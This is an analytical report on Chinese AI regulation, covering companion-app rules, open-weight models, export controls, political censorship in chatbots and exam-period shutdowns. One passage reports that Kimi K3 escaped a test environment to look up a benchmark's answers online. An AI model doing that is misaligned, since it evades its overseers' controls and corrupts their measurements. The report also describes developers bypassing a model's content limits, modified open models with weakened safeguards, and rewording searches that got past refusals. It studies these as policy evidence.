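The CAC had published a draft on 27 December 2025. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* includes a translation. Comparing the draft with the final text shows that most of the changes helped companies.

| Subject | Draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Emotional interaction | Sustained emotional interaction, with named exemptions |
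| Minors | Companionship with a guardian's consent | No virtual partners or relatives |
| Older users | No imitation of their relatives | Guidance and risk warnings |
| Suicide or self-harm | A human takes over the conversation | The provider intervenes and contacts a guardian or emergency contact |
| Training on users' conversations | Separate consent for all of them | Separate consent for sensitive personal information |
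| Fines | None of its own | 10,000 to 200,000 yuan |

The change on training data probably mattered most to large firms. Existing standards let them train on conversations by default, as long as users can opt out. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* translates a commentary by Chen He, a data compliance manager, who asked whether users would agree if the request popped up when they opened the app. Singer and Sheehan (2026), in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here’s What It’s Doing About Them*, correctly identified this provision as likely to be softened. They also reported Jeremy Daum's objection that the human takeover could make a crisis worse by suddenly bringing a stranger into a private conversation.

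The draft would have given parents the right to have a teenager's chat history deleted. Geopolitechs gave the hypothetical example of a 16-year-old losing years of conversations because a parent had decided the child was addicted. The final text drops this right. It also lets users copy their chat history, which many soon needed to do, whereas the draft only let them delete it.

### Three withdrawals

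Tencent removed user-built companions from its Yuanbao chatbot on 30 June. Doubao announced on 3 July that its agents would go offline on 15 July. On 4 July, Qwen said it would disable human-like and user-built agents on 10 July and its other agent functions by 15 July (Stanciuc, 2026, *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns*). Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规下监管如何真正落地* (2026) reports that Doubao switched its agents off at about 7 p.m. on the day the rules took effect, and Qwen did so late that night.

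The withdrawals were smaller than the word "agent" suggests. Maynard explains in *China's Anthropomorphic-AI Rules and the Removal of Companion Chatbots* that Chinese companies use the same term (智能体) for a chatbot with a fixed persona and for software that carries out tasks. They kept developing the task software.

Maynard also reports that Shanghai's regulator removed more than 14,000 user-built chatbots in a campaign. The first phase of the 2026 national campaign covered just over 14,000 AI products. If the Shanghai removals were part of that campaign, nearly all of those "products" may have been user-built chatbots on a few Shanghai platforms.

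The measures did not require companies to withdraw companions for adults, and ByteDance still offers them in a separate app, Maoxiang. Lawyers told the Economic Observer that a separate app is the safest arrangement because one set of controls doesn't have to suit both a general assistant and a companion. Companions were also not a very attractive business. Once a company excludes people who want sexual content, at most about 30 percent of the remaining users come back the next day, and voice and images make each conversation much more expensive to run. Doubao's notice referred only to "product function adjustments".

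Doubao had more than 8 million agents in May 2024, so many users stood to lose characters. It kept a read-only archive until 15 October, while Qwen kept none. The Next Web's *Doubao’s AI companions are gone* says that neither app let users take a character with them, but Sixth Tone's *China’s Chatbot Users Are Grieving the Loss of Their AI Partners* (2026) describes a three-month period for moving characters to Maoxiang. The reports probably differ because, according to the Economic Observer, users could transfer some data to Maoxiang, but the character would not remember their past conversations.

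### Where the users went

Most of the moves journalists described were between Chinese apps. Beijing Daily found that Maoxiang, Xingye and Zhumengdao were among the most discussed destinations, and that rival companies were advertising to Doubao's and Qwen's users. 娱乐资本论's *千万人与豆包AI伴侣共度的最后一周，哪些小厂在“商战”中喝汤？* (2026) presents this as a commercial battle in which small firms picked up business that the large companies had given up. According to Sixth Tone's *China Bans AI Romantic Partners, Virtual Relatives for Minors* (2026), several apps reported an influx of users and began to require identity checks.

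*Chinese users of AI companions bereft after government tightens regulations* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, describes people who tried to rebuild lost companions by loading their old chats into another app. A user surnamed Chen had exchanged more than 35,000 messages with a Doubao agent modelled on a former boyfriend. Chen moved the data to Maoxiang and then paid to create another version elsewhere, but told Sixth Tone that it never felt the same. Chen would gladly have paid Doubao to reopen the feature. A different model answers differently even with the same instructions and transcript, so a companion is harder to replace than a coding assistant.

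There seems to be no report that Tencent, ByteDance or Alibaba had restored the withdrawn features by December 2026. These accounts also don't describe a large move to foreign companion services or to models run on people's own computers. Both would take more effort than signing up for a legal Chinese app, so most adults had little reason to try. People who want sexual conversations, which Chinese apps are not allowed to offer, have a stronger reason, but they are less likely to tell a journalist.

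The market for adults kept growing. 骨朵网络影视's *七夕怪谈* (2026) reported in August that companion products were launching in quick succession before Qixi, a Chinese festival for couples. One of them, EVE, offered subscriptions at 68, 128 and 328 yuan a month (about 9 to 45 dollars). Other developers focused on customers abroad, whom the measures do not cover. None of this evades the measures. Adults lost particular characters, which was painful for some, but they could still lawfully get an AI companion within minutes.

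An older case more closely resembles the return of a removed service. In April 2023 MiniMax withdrew its companion app Glow from several app stores because of pornographic content. Glow's product manager told Chinese media that 80 percent of users had suggestive or explicit conversations with the companions they created. MiniMax now runs Xingye, which serves much the same demand. But Xingye operates openly and has a mode for minors, so it is better described as a corrected successor than a disguised relaunch.

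### The Alien Chat prosecution

Developers who allow sexual content risk prison, a much heavier penalty than a fine under the measures. In September 2025, according to Chinese press reports, a court in Shanghai's Xuhui district convicted two developers of the companion app Alien Chat of producing obscene material for profit. One received four years in prison and the other 18 months. They had written instructions that bypassed the underlying model's restrictions on sexual content. Both appealed, and a higher Shanghai court heard the case in January 2026.

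The case depends on who counts as producing the text when a model writes it in a private conversation. Users prompted the conversations and the developers did not write them, but the developers chose instructions that made sexual answers more likely, and they charged for access. If higher courts accept the reasoning behind the conviction, any developer in China who deliberately loosens a model's sexual limits for paying customers could go to prison, even if every customer is an adult. The longer sentence in the Alien Chat case is also more than twice what Zhang received for selling undressing software, although nobody in the case had made fake nudes of a real person.

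This threat deters people with an identifiable business in China. It probably does little to stop a minor from signing up to a legal companion app by posing as an adult.

### How well the apps recognised minors

Southern Metropolis Daily's *AI拟人化新规前夜，实测十款应用未成年人模式，仍默许亲密交互* (2026) tested ten companion apps just before the rules took effect. All ten had a minor mode, but only two had a way to verify a minor's identity. Most of the others required only a code sent to a mobile phone, and at least one let the reporter start without an account.

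None of the ten minor modes fully blocked intimate role-play. Several apps refused a romance at first but accepted one later in the same conversation, even though the reporter had already told them that the user was a minor. Some agreed to chat all night. The test shows how unprepared the industry was, but it took place before the new prohibition applied, so it does not show how many apps later broke the rule.

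When reporters tried again after the rules took effect, Beijing Daily's *“AI陪伴”新规落地，多平台未成年人使用权限进一步收紧* (2026) found that EVE and another app now required a name and identity number before use. Zhumengdao, Maoxiang and Xingye let new users start without an immediate check. On social media, some minors said nothing had changed for them, while others said an update had forced them to verify their identity.

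Users whom an app identified as minors faced substantial restrictions. Some lost the characters they had been talking to and could not change their status back. Zhumengdao limited minors to 40 minutes of use a day and 200 yuan (about 27 dollars) of spending a month. Xingye blocked them between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. and asked for a guardian's name, identity number and phone number.

These companies have a financial reason not to check too closely for minors. Xingye and its overseas counterpart, Talkie, had 1.39 million paying users in the first three quarters of 2025 and brought in 35.1 percent of MiniMax's revenue. Beijing Daily's reporter often saw offers to unlock a character's secrets for a few yuan, while the label identifying the character as AI was in small grey text, barely visible against the background. When the reporter rang the complaints number on Xingye's website, a recording said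 the line was out of service.

Even with a stricter check, minors could still use an adult's identity. A real-name check compares a name and identity number with official records, so it can show that the number belongs to an adult, but not that the adult is using the phone. Within a day of the rules taking effect, minors were discussing online whether a parent's identity card would work, and hoping that apps would not ask for a face scan. EVE's home page warned parents to keep their details safe and not to give children a device on which the parents had already verified their own identity.

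### What happened with video games

China has used the same tools on video games for years. In 2019 it limited minors to 90 minutes of online play on weekdays and three hours on weekends, and banned play between 10 p.m. and 8 a.m. Games companies had to check players' real names. The companion rules include the same identity checks, minor modes and spending controls, and Singer and Sheehan call the draft the first use of these tools on AI. The results for games are the best available guide to what the companion rules might achieve.

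Zendle, Flick and colleagues (2023) published the largest measurement of the 2019 limits' effect in Nature Human Behaviour, under the title *No evidence that Chinese playtime mandates reduced heavy gaming in one segment of the video games industry*. They analysed more than 7 billion hours of play from over 2 billion Chinese accounts and tens of thousands of games, using records from the games themselves rather than players' own reports. They found no credible fall in heavy play after the limits took effect. In any given week, an account was 1.14 times as likely to be used for heavy play as before.

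The study's main weakness is that its data did not identify which players were minors. If minors had owned a tenth of the heavily used accounts and the limits had halved heavy play among them, the total would have fallen by only 5 percent, and a modest rise among adults would have hidden the drop. A before-and-after comparison also cannot separate the effect of the limits from the effects of other changes at the time. The study is good evidence that the 2019 rules did not transform Chinese gaming as a whole, but much weaker evidence that they failed to restrain children.

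On the other hand, one would expect children who had borrowed an identity to be using accounts registered to adults. A study of only the accounts registered to minors would have missed them and might have reported a large success.

The government tightened the limits in 2021. Minors may now play online games only from 8 to 9 p.m. on Fridays, Saturdays, Sundays and public holidays, or three hours in an ordinary week. In November 2022 the state-affiliated China Game Industry Research Institute reported that over 75 percent of minors played for less than three hours a week, and officials claimed to have curbed internet addiction.

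Zhangshao, Egliston and Carter, games researchers at the University of Sydney, are more sceptical in an article republished by Nspirement. They cite a survey in which more than 77 percent of minors had evaded the real-name check by registering accounts in the names of older relatives or friends. Others rented or bought accounts through shopping platforms, and some reportedly fooled face recognition.

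Both figures could be accurate. A child who once used a grandparent's account may still play only two hours a week, so widespread evasion does not rule out a real fall in playing time. But the official figure could also miss play on borrowed accounts, depending on how the institute collected it. A convincing test would compare how long children play now, on any account, with how long they played before 2021.

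The black market also gives some idea of what evasion costs. In one fraud, nearly 3,000 minors trying to get around the limits lost an average of about 29 yuan (4 dollars) each, or just over 86,000 yuan in total. Many teenagers could pay that from pocket money. Minors can also use a parent's identity number for free if the parent agrees or doesn't notice.

These limits probably work best on younger children, whose parents support the limits, and on minors who were never very interested in companion chatbots. A lonely 16-year-old who has talked to the same character every night for a year has a much stronger motive to borrow an adult's identity. Such users are also the ones who most need the protection of the companion rules.

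Companion apps have one advantage over games in spotting minors, because users tell them about their lives. One Maoxiang user received a warning about possible underage use after mentioning growing taller, but could close it and carry on. An app that responded to such signs with a face check could catch many children who had used a parent's identity number. It would also flag some adults, such as those writing as teenage characters in a story, and many of them would hesitate to show their faces to an app that holds their most private conversations. Providers that introduced such checks would lose paying customers among both children and adults, so few are likely to do so unless the CAC spells out what it means by "effective measures".

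## Open-weight models that anyone can download

The company behind a companion app can require a face scan because every conversation passes through its servers. The developer of an open-weight model gives up this kind of control by publishing the model's trained parameters, or weights, as files that anyone with the right hardware can copy, run and alter. DeepSeek and Moonshot, two of China's best-known AI companies, release models this way.

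People who have downloaded an open-weight model can keep and share their copies even if the developer withdraws it, whereas users of a chatbot that regulators close lose access unless it comes back. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, points out that nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it. One measure of permeability is the delay before a removed service returns, and for these models that delay is effectively zero.

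Price and effort still limit who can run the largest open-weight models. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the Beijing government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM* (2026). Even at one byte per parameter, the files would take up 2.8 terabytes, far more than a home computer can hold in memory. Most people who want to use K3 therefore depend on a company to run it, and regulators can supervise that company. Many other open-weight models, however, are small enough to run at home.

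### What Chinese law covers

China has no law specifically for open-weight models. The national legislature put AI legislation in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, but no official draft of a general AI law has appeared. According to Legal 500, the new AI article in the Cybersecurity Law sets no detailed duties for companies. Regulators have to rely on rules about public services, hosting platforms and training data.

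Under the Interim Measures, a start-up that downloads a DeepSeek model and opens a public chatbot must register like any other provider, though perhaps only with the local office. Publishing the weights does not fit the definition of a service well, because a model generates nothing until someone runs it. DeepSeek and Moonshot also run public chatbots, so this makes little difference to them. A university laboratory that publishes only the weights probably does not have to register.

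Regulators can also act against the sites that host files. The best evidence is Wang's report that nine open-source datasets, which Wang describes as illegal, went offline in the first phase of the 2026 campaign. Wang doesn't name the datasets, so outsiders can't easily check whether copies remain elsewhere. A Chinese site could delist a model just as easily, though copies might likewise remain elsewhere.

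Rules on training data, such as the national standard's limit on illegal or harmful material, may have more lasting effects, because whatever a developer leaves out of training is missing from every copy of the model, including copies abroad. Wang also reports that DeepSeek added checks for anomalies when it collects and prepares data.

The rules do not cover downloaded models used privately, in-house or for research. A Brazilian company that uses a Chinese model to serve customers in Brazil does not have to register either. Criminal law still applies to what people do with a model. Zhang went to prison for selling undressing software based on a freely available foreign image model.

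### Hosted and downloaded versions

A developer can restrict a model's answers by training it to avoid certain subjects or by adding filters that check questions and answers. *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (2026) explains that such filters affect only the developer's own service, whereas restrictions in the weights come with every copy.

DeepSeek's official app used both methods for R1, the model that made the company famous in early 2025. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes filters that could interrupt or overwrite R1's answers on politically sensitive topics. DeepSeek's API behaved similarly. *Information Suppression in Large Language Models* (2025) reports a test of 646 sensitive topics, nearly all in Chinese, in which some requests returned an error message instead of an answer.

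A finance benchmark shows more clearly that a refusal can come from outside the model. *Can Open-Weight Models Compete on Financial Text Comprehension?* (2026) reports that Moonshot's API rejected 20 questions to Kimi K2.6 as "high risk", but the model answered all 20 when the same requests went to the same Moonshot servers through a third party. The access route must have caused the refusals. Moonshot hosted the model both times, so the result does not show how a downloaded copy would behave.

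The evidence on copies that other people run is mixed. *Auditing Proprietary Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers to 100 questions on topics sensitive in China. R1's answers differed significantly from those of a group of mostly Western models, but the answers from a copy of R1 on Amazon's cloud did not. On sensitive questions about American politics, neither version's answers differed significantly from the group's.

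*R1dacted* (2025), however, found that R1 still censored its answers when it ran locally, without DeepSeek's filters. The researchers then gave the 10,030 prompts they had collected for R1 to DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model that had contributed to R1's training. V3 censored 13.4 percent of them, a much lower rate than R1's. Related models from one company can evidently differ a lot in how much censorship their weights contain. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) also cites research in which R1's censorship carried over to models distilled from it.

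These findings may not conflict, because *R1dacted* used prompts especially likely to trigger censorship, and Amazon may have set up its copy differently. A downloaded Chinese model is probably less restricted than the official app, but still restricted to some degree.

China's registration standard requires a model to pass the standard's tests without extra filters, which gives developers a reason to put some restrictions in the weights. *What a Model Refuses* compared ten models and found that the Chinese ones were more likely to refuse a request about China than the same request about a foreign or fictional country. This gap also appeared in open-weight models. The study could not show that regulation caused the gap, since models from different countries also differ in their training data and design.

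Users can also undo restrictions in the weights. Altered versions of open-weight models with weakened safeguards are in circulation, and a test described in the counter-terrorism journal CTC Sentinel (2026) found almost no guardrails on them.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

One response is to leave a dangerous skill out of the model. Moonshot removed material on cyberattacks from the training text for Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026, and from the tasks it used for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success. *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (Baptista, 2026) reports that the company tried to preserve general coding skills and did not want its open models to extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability".

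Moonshot measured the effect with its own test of finding and exploiting software flaws.

| Model | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the cuts | 90.5% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5 to 19 percent. But they cancelled only about a sixth of the improvement since K3, which Moonshot released three months earlier, so the new model is still far better at hacking. General programming ability probably accounts for much of the remaining improvement, since someone who understands code well can often find its flaws.

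The cuts worked by Moonshot's own standard. Without them, K3.1 Pro would have scored higher than DeepSeek's open model, but the released version scored slightly lower. K3.1 Pro therefore gave attackers little that they could not already get from a downloadable model. However, the standard depends on what competitors release. If another developer publishes a stronger model, Moonshot could release one just as strong and still claim not to have extended the frontier.

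The cuts may also not be permanent, because anyone with the weights, suitable data and enough computing power can train the model further. Neither Constantin nor Baptista reports a test of how easily further training could restore the missing skill.

### The October 2026 export controls

Chinese officials have generally encouraged open models. The Beijing government promoted K3 as the largest in the world, and in September 2026 a Commerce Ministry official announced that Chinese models had been downloaded more than 10 billion times worldwide, according to Yangcheng Pai's *商务部：中国的人工智能大模型全球累计下载量突破100亿次* (2026). The number of users is far smaller, since one company's automated systems may download the same model many times.

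On 16 October the Commerce Ministry (MOFCOM) and the science ministry proposed adding 40 technologies, including 23 in AI, to China's export control list. MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. The exemption reflects a practical limit, because export controls could not retrieve existing copies.

Xinhua reported the ministry's explanation of how the draft would apply to different ways of taking AI abroad:

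| What a Chinese company does | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Continues to share technology that is already public | Exempt |
| Publishes listed AI technology as open source | Near-automatic licence |
| Offers foreigners a restricted model through an API, website or app | Not covered |
| Installs a restricted model on its own cloud abroad | Covered, but eligible for a near-automatic licence |
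| Installs a restricted model elsewhere abroad | Covered by the licensing rules |
| Exports technology for generating malicious code with AI | Banned |

The ministry told reporters that the controls were partly meant to keep hostile groups from getting tools for attacking critical infrastructure. Yet the draft would set an easier procedure for an open release, which any such group could download, than for installing a model on a known foreign customer's servers. It therefore seems better suited to tracking commercial transfers of technology than to preventing misuse. The ban on exporting technology for generating malicious code is stricter, but it is unclear whether it would cover a general coding model that can also write malware.

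Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they license a listed technology for use abroad or transfer its ownership. They must state the recipient, country, intended use and expected value, although an open release has no single recipient. According to ChinaTechNews' *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026), an account affiliated with the state broadcaster reported on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open releases and overseas licensing. The report came six days after the draft appeared, so registration does not yet look like much of an obstacle.

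Beijing could still become stricter. In July, officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about possible limits on foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones (AsiaOne, *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*, 2026). A ban on publishing such models would be much easier to enforce than a recall, because few companies can train them and the government knows which companies those are. Caputo warns in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) that this may become harder if new training methods let many more companies develop leading models.

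### Whether openness is worth the risk

The main objection to open release is that mistakes are permanent. Baptista notes that a developer is less able to restrict access, monitor use or update safeguards once the files have spread. If Moonshot finds a dangerous flaw in a hosted model, it can fix the problem for all its customers, but someone who has downloaded the model can ignore the fix, and for some kinds of harm one malicious user with a copy is enough. In August 2026, K3 drew scrutiny for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* quotes a warning from the UK's AI Security Institute that the growing cyber skills of open models create "a persistent and irreversible risk of misuse".

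Moonshot argues that open models help more organisations inspect and secure their own software, including older systems that get little attention. Outsiders can also examine the models themselves. Researchers could look for censorship in R1's weights because they were public, whereas they can't easily tell whether a closed model's refusal comes from training or from a filter. Open models are also often cheaper, and a hospital or small company can run one without sending confidential records to anyone else.

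Some of this scrutiny is possible without publishing a model to everyone. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its British counterpart tested K3's hacking skills before Moonshot published the weights. They found it stronger than GLM-5.2, the most capable open model at hacking as of June, but well behind the leading closed models. Such testing can identify dangerous abilities while a developer can still remove them. But a hospital that wants to run its own model would still need the weights.

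The case for openness is strongest when defenders have time to prepare. The British institute estimated that open models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones, down from six to ten months at the start of 2025. During this gap, software companies can use the stronger closed models to find and fix flaws before attackers can download a comparable model. A shorter gap gives them less time, and the owners of the neglected older systems that Moonshot hopes to help are probably the least likely to act in time.

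## Where the rules hold: political content and exam periods

Regulators can't recall a downloaded model, but most AI users in China rely on chatbots that a few large companies run on their own servers. These companies have closely followed official wishes on politics and on the national university entrance exam. Their behaviour is the best evidence against the claim that Chinese AI rules are generally easy to get around.

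### How companies come to filter political answers

The Interim Measures require AI services to uphold "core socialist values" and prohibit content that incites subversion or harms the nation's image. Neither rule specifies which answers to block, so developers must decide this themselves to produce the keyword list and pass the tests needed for registration. They must also work out which political questions are harmless, because a model that refuses everything would fail the tests.

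Officials keep checking models after launch. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China* (Pan and Xu, 2026) cites a Carnegie Endowment report that CAC teams audited models, focusing strongly on politically sensitive questions. According to the CAC's account of its 2025 campaign, which the paper also quotes, the AI developer Baichuan stopped using questionable data sources and the security company 360 improved its detection of politically sensitive and pornographic text.

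The companies bear the risk if a filter fails. Batke and Edelson's *Meatspace* explains that China has long governed social media this way. Platforms must remove illegal content themselves, and officials can fine, suspend or close those that don't. One video-streaming executive received 42 months in prison for letting too much pornography circulate. Officials rarely explain in advance what counts as an offense such as endangering national security, so a cautious company has good reason to block more than the rules clearly require.

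This arrangement depends on large companies far more than on local officials. Batke and Edelson cite a 2022 study by sociologists at the University of Macau, who found that staff in local censorship offices reported posts one at a time, using the same button as ordinary users.

### What Chinese and American models refuse

Pan and Xu asked four Chinese and five American models 145 questions about Chinese politics. Most of the questions concerned people or events that Chinese censors had suppressed elsewhere. When the researchers asked in Chinese, Baichuan's model refused about 60 percent of the time, DeepSeek's about 36 percent, Baidu's Ernie Bot 32 percent and ChatGLM 10 percent. No American model refused more than 2.8 percent.

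Some of the answers were as unhelpful as refusals because they were false. About 22 percent of DeepSeek's responses were completely inaccurate, compared with 6 to 10 percent for the American models. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for work on nuclear weapons. Such errors may arise partly because censors have kept many subjects out of the Chinese text that models learn from.

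Language explains only a small part of the gap between Chinese and American models. Models generally refused more often in Chinese than in English, but this difference was much smaller than the gap between the two groups. That gap also shrank on 30 less sensitive questions, so weaker technology or different customers are unlikely to explain all of it. ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was the only one of the four from before the Interim Measures took effect. This is consistent with regulation increasing refusals, but ChatGLM's academic origins could also explain it, and one model is very little evidence.

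The study is somewhat dated, since Pan and Xu compiled the questions in June 2023 and only two of the nine models date from 2025. They also used APIs, whereas consumer apps can add restrictions. Ernie Bot, for example, sometimes ended a conversation and erased it from the user's history. The refusal rates therefore probably understate the filtering ordinary users encounter.

*What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* tested newer models, including Doubao, DeepSeek, Qwen and Kimi. Its best experiment used requests for help with lawful, peaceful political activity. The researchers wrote each request in three versions, changing only the names of the cities and the word for the government. These are the refusal rates in English:

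| Models | Set in China | Set in a foreign democracy | Set in a fictional place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Chinese models | 86.1% | 24.0% | 28.5% |
| Four American models | 22.9% | 0.0% | 0.3% |

Kimi gave detailed help with organising a petition in a Canadian city, but refused to help with the same petition in Chinese cities and pointed the user to official channels.

The Chinese models also refused more often when a request would help to organise people (59.7 percent) than when it only expressed an opinion (32.6 percent). This held even for activities that supported the government. Earlier research found the same pattern in Chinese social media censorship, where criticism often survived but calls to collective action did not. General caution about sensitive subjects would not produce a pattern this specific.

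The models were nevertheless less selective than the social media censors. They refused 42 percent of requests that criticised the government without organising anyone. When the researchers asked the models only to classify such requests, the three that never refused this task recognised them as non-mobilising 95.2 percent of the time. They could tell the difference but refused anyway, as one would expect if developers feared punishment for permissive answers more than complaints about excessive refusals. The study can't rule out other causes.

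These English results would be a poor guide to what a user in Shanghai sees. In Chinese, the gap in outright refusal rates between requests set in China and those set abroad was about 42 percentage points smaller than in English. This is partly because the models deflected more often in Chinese, for example by recommending official channels or giving heavily qualified advice. They did this in 23 percent of political answers in Chinese, compared with 2 percent in English. Counting deflections as refusals widens the gap in Chinese, but it remains smaller than the one in English.

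In the study's broadest comparison, the gap between Chinese and American models' refusal rates was 18 percentage points larger for harmful political requests than for other harmful requests. With only eight models, chance could easily have produced this difference. The political requests asked for help with acts such as rigging elections or planning a coup, which American developers also have reason to block. Pan and Xu mostly asked for information, so the two results are compatible.

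American models have this problem too. Fortune (2026) reports that the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, ran tests from Australia on ten models, most of them American, and found that they sometimes behaved as if the speech restrictions of authoritarian countries applied to users elsewhere. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) found that Chinese companies' models refused more questions about Chinese political figures than about others, but some of these refusals were only statements that the model had no information about the person. Neither finding comes close to explaining a difference between 86 and 23 percent.

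### The exam-hour shutdowns

The gaokao, China's national university entrance exam, largely decides who gets into university and where. About 13.35 million people took it in June 2025. A candidate could photograph a question and get an answer from a chatbot within seconds. During the exam, the leading AI companies switched off their chatbots' photo recognition.

Alibaba's Qwen, Tencent's Yuanbao, ByteDance's Doubao and Moonshot's Kimi all took part in the gaokao restrictions, and Arab Times also lists DeepSeek. The restrictions applied during exam hours, according to Fortune (2025), and Doubao told users that it would resume answering afterwards. The blocks varied by company. City News Service's *AI Platforms to Restrict Exam Assistance Features During Gaokao* (2026) describes tests in which Kimi rejected every image, while Doubao recognised landscapes but refused exam questions. Quark, another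 Alibaba app, closed its question-answering service but kept general image recognition.

The companies did this again in 2026. Asia Business Daily's *AI Also Pauses* (2026) relays a CCTV report that the main platforms would restrict exam-related features during the exam, from 7 to 10 June, and that homework apps for younger pupils would do the same. On the first morning, Southern Metropolis Daily reporters outside a school in Shenzhen sent a picture of a mock exam paper to several chatbots. Doubao, Yuanbao, Qwen and DeepSeek all declined to help. Although this was only one test in one city, it is better evidence of compliance than a company's promise.

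It is less clear whether anyone ordered the shutdowns. In 2025 Doubao told users that it was suspending answers "according to relevant requirements", which suggests it had been given some instruction. In April 2026 the education ministry, the CAC and the police met about exam security and promised to crack down on high-tech cheating. 闪电新闻, the news service of Shandong's state broadcaster, mentions a document in which five ministries called for action against cheating with AI. The document is probably the Chinese Ministry of Education's *"AI + Education" Action Plan* (2026), a general policy for schools and universities published the same month.

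On the other hand, less than two weeks before the 2026 exam, Doubao's customer service told a reporter that photo-based answers would be suspended, although no official notice had arrived. Baidu had received no directive either, and iFlytek expected that all the major models would impose some limits even without concrete instructions. 闪电新闻 called the restrictions an industry consensus, and a commentary on China.com.cn called them technical self-discipline.

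"Self-discipline" does not rule out official pressure. Chinese internet companies have signed self-discipline pledges since 2002, through industry associations with close links to the government. Officials may have given private instructions, or the companies may have known what officials expected without being told. By the second year an order was probably unnecessary, because the restriction lasted only a few hours a day and a cheating scandal traced to one company's chatbot could have done that company lasting damage.

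The shutdown had gaps. Text conversations still worked in 2026, according to 定焦One's *大厂AI，激战高考* (2026), so an accomplice could presumably have typed out a question. The Chinese companies' restrictions also did not stop anyone from using a foreign model through a relay, or a downloaded model. Wearable devices were another concern. *Eyeglasses to be inspected to stop gaokao cheating* (蔺, 2026) reports that several provinces inspected candidates' glasses, and an industry source in 极目新闻's *2026年高考多地升级眼镜安检，智能眼镜到底有多强* (2026) warned that smart glasses could help people cheat even without an internet connection.

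A candidate would also have had to get a device past security and get around the signal jammers. Because the shutdown was only one of several protections, a low rate of cheating would not prove that it had worked. The tests show that the companies complied, but they don't show whether fewer people cheated as a result.

### What the two cases have in common

In both cases, officials care a great deal about the matter and deal with a handful of large companies. These companies could lose their brands, offices and hundreds of millions of users. But this can't fully explain why the rules hold, because some of the same companies do much worse on other rules. ByteDance, for example, owns both Doubao, which blocked exam questions, and Douyin, which must label AI videos.

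A breach of the exam restrictions is much easier to detect than a missing label on an AI video. Anyone with a phone can send Doubao a mock exam paper and publish the result, but nobody can reliably tell whether an unlabelled video came from an AI model. Forbidden political answers are also easy to recognise and share as screenshots, and CAC officials can test the chatbots themselves.

The cost of compliance also matters. Blocking photographs for a few hours during exams loses a company very little, while a strict age check on a companion app drives away paying customers. *Alibaba and ByteDance quash human-like bots* reports that Doubao and Qwen closed their custom personas before the companion rules took effect, and the same reasoning helps to explain why. Political filtering costs more, since it annoys users and requires constant work, but a company that neglected it could lose permission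 to operate. Political filtering and the exam-period blocks have too many features in common to show which feature matters most. The weaker results on labelling and age checks suggest that large companies and official attention are not enough by themselves to make a rule hold.

### How many people look for a way round

Someone determined to get a political answer often can. In *What a Model Refuses*, an automated search for different wordings eventually got answers to 74.5 percent of the requests that Chinese models had first refused in English. The filters still affect most users, who won't make this effort and may not realise they have a reason to. Unlike a deleted post or a blocked website, a vague or false answer from a chatbot leaves little sign that anything is missing. Pan and Xu point out that people who want to learn about a sensitive subject lose the most, while those who already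 know about it lose little because they often ask only to test the system. Roberts's theory of friction should therefore apply particularly well to political answers.

The Great Firewall's designers also expected some people to get through. Batke and Edelson, in *The Future of the Locknet*, describe a "good enough" system that estimates how likely traffic is to be forbidden and tolerates some misses. Domestic platforms keep most people inside the firewall by offering what they want, and Apple's Chinese app store does not carry VPNs. The state also gives some people, such as researchers who need foreign code, better access when this serves its purposes. Many people who get past the firewall on their own want entertainment or tools for work, so the number of VPN users would overstate how many are trying to escape political censorship.

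The 2022 estimate that about 3 percent of Chinese internet users got round the firewall does not show how many of them used foreign AI, but the relay data allow a very rough guess. Team Cymru's eight-day sample averaged about 13 Chinese or Hong Kong internet addresses per relay. If all 80,000 relay servers in its larger count had been equally busy, they would have had about a million such addresses in total, compared with 345 million monthly users for Doubao alone.

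This guess could be badly wrong, because counting addresses and servers is a poor way to estimate the number of customers, and the data omit people who reach ChatGPT or Claude through a VPN. But even ten million users would be only about 3 percent of Doubao's total. They would still be disproportionately important, because they include engineers at Chinese technology companies.

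## Why removed services return

A few large companies comply with Chinese rules on political answers and exam questions, while resold foreign models have returned to the market after each crackdown. The other cases fall in between.

| Rule | Actors to supervise | Cost of re-entry | Official priority | After enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No resale of ChatGPT on Chinese platforms | Many sellers, a few platforms | A new account or listing | High in early 2023, lower later | Some accounts stopped within weeks, but sellers were trading in 2025 |
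| No unregistered relays | At least 10,867 servers on 457 networks | 2,000 to 5,000 yuan | Low, except for fraud and data leaks | Several large relays probably closed, but the trade continued |
| Registration of AI apps | Thousands of developers, a few app stores | A company and a new filing | Medium | Many removals, no well-documented return in disguise |
| No undressing tools | Unknown number of sellers, some on foreign platforms | Very little, since software is easy to copy | High | Sellers went to prison, but tools stayed on sale |
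| Labels on AI content | A few large platforms, millions of users | Posting again | Medium | Unlabelled videos remained easy to find |
| No virtual partners for minors | A limited number of apps | For a minor, an adult's identity number | High | Large companies withdrew features, but age checks stayed weak elsewhere |
| Political filtering | A few large companies | Permission to operate | Very high | Most users get filtered answers |
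| Exam-period blocks | A few large companies | Permission to operate | High for a few days a year | Companies complied two years running |

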